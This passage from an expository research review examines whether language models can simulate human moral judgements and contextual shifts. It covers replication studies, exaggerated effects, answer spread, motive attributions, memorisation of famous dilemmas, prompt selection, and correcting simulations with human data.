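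A model can pass a demanding test in this order and fail an easier one. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) cites a set of 11 behavioural economics experiments in which simulations predicted individuals accurately but reproduced only about half of the differences between conditions. To see how this can happen, suppose 40 of 100 people would kill the gang's leader for strangers (the neutral version), and 12 more would do so for their own family. A simulation that gives each person's true neutral answer to both versions is right about all 100 people in the neutral version and 88 in the family version. It is 94% accurate overall but shows none of the 12-point shift between versions.

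### Average ratings and contrasts

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations by two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with ratings by 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models tended to rate good and neutral acts higher than people did, and bad acts lower. A correlation does not show this kind of exaggeration.

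The models also used only 9 and 16 different scores across the 60 situations, while the human averages took 57 different values. A model with nine scores gives each one to nearly seven situations on average, so a small change to a vignette may not change its score. The researcher would then record no shift where people show a modest one. The human averages take more values partly because the mean of hundreds of ratings can fall almost anywhere on the scale, while a single reply tends to be a round number. Averaging many replies would give the models a finer scale, but it would not stop them exaggerating or make them respond to a changed meaning. The models in Schröder and colleagues' rewording test mostly failed to respond to changed meanings, despite near-perfect correlations on the original sentences.

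Contrasts between conditions are a better test of context. Cui and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Replication of Scenario-Based Experiments in Psychology and Management*, repeated 156 published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. All three models showed the weakness with interactions mentioned earlier, reproducing 46% to 63% of them, compared with 73% to 81% of the main effects. Their effects were also about two to three times as large as the human ones on Fisher's z scale, which converts a correlation r as follows:

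z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

A human effect of r = 0.20 has a Fisher's z of 0.203. Multiplying z by 2.5 gives 0.51, which corresponds to r = 0.47. In Cohen's d, the effect increases from 0.41 to 1.06.

A model that exaggerates the effects of context can more easily achieve a high replication rate. If it responded strongly to every change, it would reproduce nearly every positive result in the right direction. This is another reason to test changes that don't affect people's judgements.

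Agreement on the direction of effects can also be weak evidence when there are few comparisons. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate three foreign-policy experiments in which people decided alone, in groups of equals, or as a leader with advisers. One experiment used a version of the disease problem, another tested whether fatalities make an incident look deliberate, and the third tested whether people discount a proposal because an adversary made it. In the two group settings, the human and simulated effects pointed the same way in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well 11% of the time. The best match was on the disease problem, where the "lives lost" wording increased risk-taking in both the human and simulated results in all three settings, but that is also the experiment a model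 is most likely to have read about.

### Spread of answers

Many simulations predict the effects found in human experiments but miss the spread of people's answers. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments from operations management, the study of how firms run their processes. The largest Qwen model reproduced the statistical conclusion of seven experiments, and the smallest reproduced three. As the title indicates, reproducing a conclusion did not ensure a realistic distribution of answers.

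In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire about moral values 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of people from 19 populations. Across six values, such as care, loyalty and purity, the variance of the model's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than that of the human answers, so the standard deviation was about 7 to 11 times smaller. They compare this procedure to asking one participant the same question repeatedly. The result does not show how much giving the model different personas would increase this variation.

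Zhu and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o detailed personas brought the spread of individual answers much closer to the human spread in two of three experiments but made little difference in the third. After discussion in groups with a leader, the average variance of members' final choices on the disease problem was 0.178 in the simulation and 0.142 among people. On the other two tasks, simulated members agreed with one another more than real members did. A simulation can therefore have a realistic spread of answers on one vignette and too little spread on another.

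### The same verdict with different motives

A model may match people's moral verdicts while attributing different motives to the person being judged. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested this with a story in which a hospital doctor, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a national newspaper. Participants rated Bauer's motives and moral character from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher compared five models with two published human samples, of 125 and 742 people. For each ending, each model answered as 200 personas matched to each sample in age, gender and student status.

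The table shows how much the average rating changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent, with the smaller human sample for comparison.

| Rating of Dr Bauer | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +2.61 | +0.62 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +3.93 | +0.62 |
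| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +3.52 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −3.07 | −0.31 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.26 |

Every model rated Bauer more favourably for speaking up, as people did. But every model also rated the whistleblower as more eager to help others, which people did not. People also suspected more hostility towards Schmitt, but the ratings from three of the five models did not show this increase. Rescaling the ratings would not remove these differences, because the only multiplier that turns a rise of 2.60 into no change is zero, which would erase the model's response altogether.

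A model's ratings can correlate strongly with people's even when the model misses a distinction that people make. Llama 3.1 8B's average character ratings for the four endings correlated with people's at 0.92, although it rated silence (4.09) and going to the newspaper (4.08) almost identically. A correlation based on only four averages doesn't mean much.

People who attributed more hostility to Bauer thought worse of Bauer's character, but this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. If suspicion of hostility drives people's judgement, then adding to the story that Bauer has long wanted Schmitt gone should lower people's opinion of Bauer more than the models'. That prediction needs its own test, because participants gave all the ratings together and it is unclear which judgement led to which. Many of the models' ratings were also at the top of the scale, which can by itself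 weaken a correlation.

Wu and Dreher also looked at sensitivity to context. One human sample read the events as a recent occurrence in their own team. The other read them as something they had heard about some time afterwards, and rated Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower. No model's average differed by more than 0.07 points between the two versions. This is weak evidence against the models, however, because the human samples also differed in average age (34 and 49) and in how the original researchers recruited them. The wording may have caused none of the difference in human ratings.

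### Which people respond

A simulation that predicts an average shift may not predict which people shift. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of an experiment and a personal trait to see whether people with more of the trait responded more strongly. The human and simulated results matched in 91 combinations (84%), and in all 91, neither showed a significant difference. People showed six significant differences and the model showed eleven, but none coincided. If the model's significant results had been spread at random, about 92 combinations would have matched. The 84% match therefore provides no evidence that the model can predict who will respond more strongly.

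In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) found similarly weak predictions of individuals. He simulated 85 people's answers on two scales, one about the belief that people get what they deserve and one about feelings towards Black and White Americans. Across more than 230 usable combinations of model, settings and prompt, the correlation between simulated and real scores never exceeded 0.40 on the first scale or 0.22 on the second.

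Success on one test also did little to predict success on another. The combinations that ranked people best on the first scale tended to be slightly worse at estimating how the two scales were related. A researcher who chooses a simulation because it matches average answers has little reason to expect it to reproduce how judgements shift with context.

### Familiar dilemmas

Context experiments often reuse famous vignettes. A model may have learned the text of the footbridge case, the usual answer, or the published difference between it and the lever case. Any of these would help the model imitate people's answers to the famous cases, but not to an unfamiliar story. Abdurahman and colleagues chose a questionnaire published in 2023 partly because GPT-3.5 was unlikely to have seen its questions word for word. Aher and colleagues wrote a new obedience scenario for the same reason, though a model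 might still recognise the structure of Milgram's experiment.

A better test is a vignette that resembles a famous one but leads people to a different judgement. In the footbridge case, for example, the large man could ask to be pushed. If people's approval rises and the model still gives the standard answer, the model is responding to the familiar dilemma and not to the change. The researcher needs to collect human answers to the altered version, since there is no published figure for it.

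Even a large benchmark can lose its value as a test if the model was trained on it. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* reports that Chiron, the model of human responses mentioned earlier, was trained on 63 of the experiments that Cui and colleagues collected. Good results on those 63 would be weak evidence of how Chiron handles new experiments. Other models may have the same problem if the materials and results were public before their training ended.

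A simulation can be valid even if the model recognises the experiment. Philosophers recognise trolley problems and still show order effects. The danger is that the model takes its answers from a published summary of the experiment and so fails on unpublished cases.

### What the model assumes about everything left unsaid

Changing one sentence can also change what a model assumes about the rest of the story. Gui and Toubia demonstrated this by asking GPT-4o mini and about 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. People bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases rose at first and then fell, even excluding the price of zero.

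To find out why, they had the model fill in missing details, such as what the customer had paid last time. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the past purchase and for competing products. Raising the price therefore changed the simulated customer's past as well, whereas the price an experimenter shows a real customer has no effect on what that customer paid before.

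Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The product costs $6" could be about a price that an experimenter has set or one that a shopper happens to find. In the notation of causal inference, these are different questions:

P(purchase | do(price = 6)) and P(purchase | price = 6)

A single prompt cannot produce the right answer to both questions, because the first holds everything else constant while the second allows for the other differences that usually go with a high price.

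In the hostage dilemma, replacing strangers with family might likewise lead a model to infer a ransom demand or an older respondent. People also fill in missing details when they read moral vignettes, so if they infer a ransom demand, a simulator should too. But the respondent's age should not depend on who the hostages are. A researcher can check for both inferences by having the model fill in details about the story and the respondent for each version, and by asking people the same questions about the story.

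Adding details to the prompt only partly solves the problem. When Gui and Toubia stated a competitor's price, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never if it cost more, a much sharper split than real shoppers would show. In another test, adding personal facts reduced the model's error at first, but the error grew again as the number of facts rose from 14 towards 30. This is probably because the model gives too much weight to anything the prompt mentions. A persona that mentions two children could distort the response to a family version of a scenario in the same way.

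Gui and Toubia prefer to address the model's hidden assumptions by describing the experiment in the prompt, including the range of prices and the fact that each customer's price is chosen at random. Across several GPT models, this reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60%. It also helped models fine-tuned on human answers. When both the training and test prompts described the design, the average error in the predicted purchase rate fell from 13.4 to 11.3 percentage points. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' choices, so some of the improvement may come from forecasting instead of playing a participant. For a famous dilemma, describing the design would also make the model more likely to recall the published result, which makes memorisation harder to rule out.

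### Choosing prompts until the result fits

Cummins measured how much the choice of model, temperature, persona and question format can change a result. The two scales correlated at 0.26 among the 85 real people, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With GPT-3.5 and one fixed prompt, varying only the temperature gave correlations of 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5.

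Cummins then reran a well-known study by Argyle and colleagues, who had found that GPT-3 reproduced the pattern of associations among survey answers such as church attendance and voting. In the original data, the simulated and human patterns correlated at 0.72. Cummins tried 66 combinations of settings. The 53 that gave usable results produced correlations from 0.23 to 0.84, so different defensible choices of settings could have made the same idea look like a success or a failure.

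A prompt chosen because it best matches human data may not match them on new dilemmas. Suppose 20 prompts estimate a contextual shift with errors centred on zero and a standard deviation of 6 points, and a prompt's error on one set of dilemmas is unrelated to its error on the next. On the first set, the best of the 20 will typically miss the human shift by less than half a point. On new dilemmas, the same prompt will miss by about 5 points, no better than a prompt picked at random.

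Cummins recommends fixing the purpose and the measure of success in advance, reporting every reasonable combination of settings, and splitting the human data in half, using one half to choose the settings and the other to test them. The split works only with enough people. For the two scales, the chosen combination gave 0.169 in the half used to choose it, close to the 0.165 among people. In the other half, it gave −0.02, against 0.357 among people. With about 42 people in each half, the first match was mostly luck. In the rerun of the survey study, which had 250 people per half, the chosen combination's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

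### Whose shifts are the standard

A model that matches human data matches only the particular people sampled, and most experiments in this field come from Western countries. Abdurahman and colleagues cite evidence that the correlation between models and people weakens as samples become less Western. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations.

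Differences between groups matter even for the trolley problem. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites a survey that offered Persian-speaking students in a bilingual programme three options at once. Of these students, 27% chose to push the man, 34% to pull the lever and 39% to do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose the lever. That is a common human answer, but more of these students chose to do nothing, and a model that always chooses the lever cannot reproduce how the group's answers were split.

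These findings concern values and base judgements, so they do not show whether contextual shifts also differ between cultures. Someone who wants to predict how people in Tehran respond to a threatened family therefore needs answers from people there to both versions of the dilemma, even if the prediction for Ohio was correct.

### Why collect human data and simulate as well

One objection is that researchers can trust a simulated shift only after comparing it with the human one, and by then they no longer need the simulation. Cummins suggests that the effort of validating a simulation might be better spent on collecting the human data. *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), a reply to Dillion and colleagues, also argues that moral psychology needs human subjects.

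The objection is decisive for a single vignette but weaker for a large collection. Suppose a researcher defines a set of 1,000 context changes, draws 30 at random and tests them on people. If the model predicts all 30 shifts in judgement within an agreed margin, its failure rate over the whole set is probably below 10%. This conclusion depends on the random draw and on having enough participants to measure each human shift precisely. It does not extend to changes outside the set.

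A more radical objection is that no machine could feasibly learn to behave like people by observing them. In *Reclaiming AI*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove this, and call existing systems "decoys" that distort our understanding of ourselves. Their proof imagines an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations s and human behaviours. She has to find a program A of limited length that produces a suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance:

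Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s contains those a person might show in situation s, and ε is a small margin. The argument is that an efficient method for finding such programs would also give an efficient way to decide whether some short program predicts a set of data perfectly or every short program does hardly better than guessing. Computer scientists think no efficient method exists for that problem.

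Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof starts with D as the distribution of human behaviour but then requires a method that works for any distribution a fast program can generate. Human behaviour has much more structure than an arbitrary distribution of that kind. The same reasoning would show that a machine cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones, although this is easy to learn.

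Guerzhoy shows that the proof fails, but he does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Whether human judgements of moral vignettes are learnable remains an empirical question. The warning about decoys is still partly justified without the theorem, since the whistleblower experiment shows how a model can reach the same verdict as humans while judging the people involved differently.

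### Correcting many simulated answers with a few human ones

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of data. In a mixed design, a small group of people answers the question, and the researcher uses their answers to correct a large simulation. Zhu and colleagues used a method called prediction-powered inference. For a contextual shift, it gives

corrected shift = S_all + (H − S_matched)

S_all is the shift among all simulated participants, H is the shift among the real people, and S_matched is the shift among those people's simulated counterparts. The term in brackets estimates the simulation's error.

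Suppose 10,000 simulated participants show a shift of 25 percentage points when the hostages are family. Two hundred real people, 100 per version, show a shift of 10 points, while simulations of the same 200 people show 22. The corrected shift is 25 + (10 − 22) = 13 points. If the model exaggerated everyone's response by another 10 points, both simulated shifts would rise by 10 and the corrected shift would stay the same.

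The correction removes bias but can add noise. A weight λ limits how much the simulation counts:

corrected shift = H + λ(S_all − S_matched)

This is the same as the formula above when λ = 1 and does not use the simulation when λ = 0. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 11.5 points.

How much the simulation helps depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated counterparts within the same version. Suppose that simulated answers vary as much as real ones, and that there are enough of them for their own sampling error to be negligible. The variance of the corrected shift, compared with using the human answers alone, is then

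1 + λ² − 2λρ

The best weight is λ = ρ, which reduces this to 1 − ρ². The next table shows how many ordinary participants the 200 people would be equivalent to.

| Correlation ρ | Full correction (λ = 1) | Best weight (λ = ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 people | 200 people |
| 0.3 | 143 people | 220 people |
| 0.5 | 200 people | 267 people |
| 0.7 | 333 people | 392 people |
| 0.9 | 1,000 people | 1,053 people |

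Below a correlation of 0.5, applying the full correction is worse than ignoring the simulation. Even with the best weight, a correlation of 0.3 saves only 20 participants. Low correlations are likely because, as the section on prompting explained, a few facts about a person do little to predict how they will react to a change of context.

Zhu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their individual experiments, the typical weight estimated from the data was only 0.11 to 0.12. If that is also roughly the correlation, 200 people's answers combined with the simulation are about as informative as 203 people's answers alone. With a quarter of the human data, the average error was 0.085 using the estimated weight, 0.086 using the human answers alone and 0.100 using the full correction.

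The full correction, which used a quarter of the human data, halved the simulation's typical error from 0.224 to 0.112, but almost all of that improvement came from the human answers. A study that combines human and simulated answers should therefore always report what the same human answers show without the simulation.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether simulated answers could correct for an unrepresentative human sample, such as one with too many people of a certain age or ideology. Across the 120,000 such samples they drew, the full correction moved the estimate in the right direction in 54% but reduced the error in only 41%, because it often overshot. It increased the average error in every experiment and at every sample size.

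Richer personas, or models trained on the same people's earlier judgements, may improve mixed designs by raising ρ. Researchers can estimate ρ from a small pilot before paying for a simulation. People still have to judge both versions of the vignette, and the judgements used to choose the prompt should not also be used to correct the simulation, or the estimated error will be too small.

Even when simulated answers don't improve an estimate, they may still help researchers decide what to test. Zhu and colleagues recommend using them to select promising treatments for human experiments. A wrong prediction then wastes some money or leads researchers to miss an effect, but it isn't published as a finding. Finding flaws in a questionnaire, as in the simulated pilots described earlier, requires even less accuracy. In a study with 12 researchers, the tool built by Hazra and colleagues often revealed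 problems that the researchers otherwise found only through human pilots or extra interviews, even when the realism of the simulated people was doubtful.

### Competence and imitation

Matching people's judgements is not enough for a model that gives moral advice. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

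Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing models for moral competence. A model may imitate moral reasoning without engaging in it, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations, some of them not moral. And a system used around the world serves people with different moral views. They call for both adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence.

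The hostage dilemma can illustrate both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial version might keep the leader, the gang and the screams but state that the hostages are already free. A model that still recommends killing the leader was responding to the familiar story. A confirmatory series might vary the chance that killing him frees anyone, from 5% to 95%, and keep everything else the same. The model should favour killing him more as that chance rises. Passing such tests would not prove that the model reasons well, since it could have learned to imitate people on these variations too. But the more unfamiliar and varied the changes, the less plausible imitation becomes as an explanation.

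Ready-made dilemmas also make the task too easy. *Discerning What Matters* criticises tests that highlight the morally relevant features in advance and do not check whether a model notices that it needs more information. Someone who asks for advice about a sick parent may leave out the parent's own wishes, and a competent adviser would ask about them. A model could match the human verdict on every complete vignette and still never ask for missing information.

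The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) gives organ allocation as an example of a decision for which a model would need proven moral competence. The kidney experiment described earlier cannot show whether the models have this competence, because it only compared their answers with people's.

### Checking a claimed context effect

Which checks matter depends on how the simulation will be used. A simulated jury must represent individuals accurately, which is not necessary for forecasting an average shift. These questions are a reasonable start for evaluating any claim that a model reproduces a context effect.

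| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Whose judgements did the researchers use? | The claim is about people in general, but the participants came from one country. |
| How large are the human and simulated shifts? | The study gives only a correlation or a significance test, without the shifts and their margins of error. |
| Could a model without the effect score as well? | Giving the same answer to both versions would produce nearly the same accuracy. |
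| What happens when people do not shift? | The model also responds to irrelevant sentences or to changes that leave people unmoved. |
| Does the shift survive a new question format? | It disappears when the answers change places. |
| Do the spread and the related judgements match? | The averages agree, but simulated people are nearly unanimous or see different motives. |
| How did the researchers choose the prompt? | They tried several on the same human data that they used for the test. |
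| Could the model know the result? | The vignette and the finding were public before its training ended. |
| What else changed in the model's version of the story? | It imagines a different respondent when the hostages are family. |
| What did the simulation add? | The human answers alone give an equally accurate estimate. |
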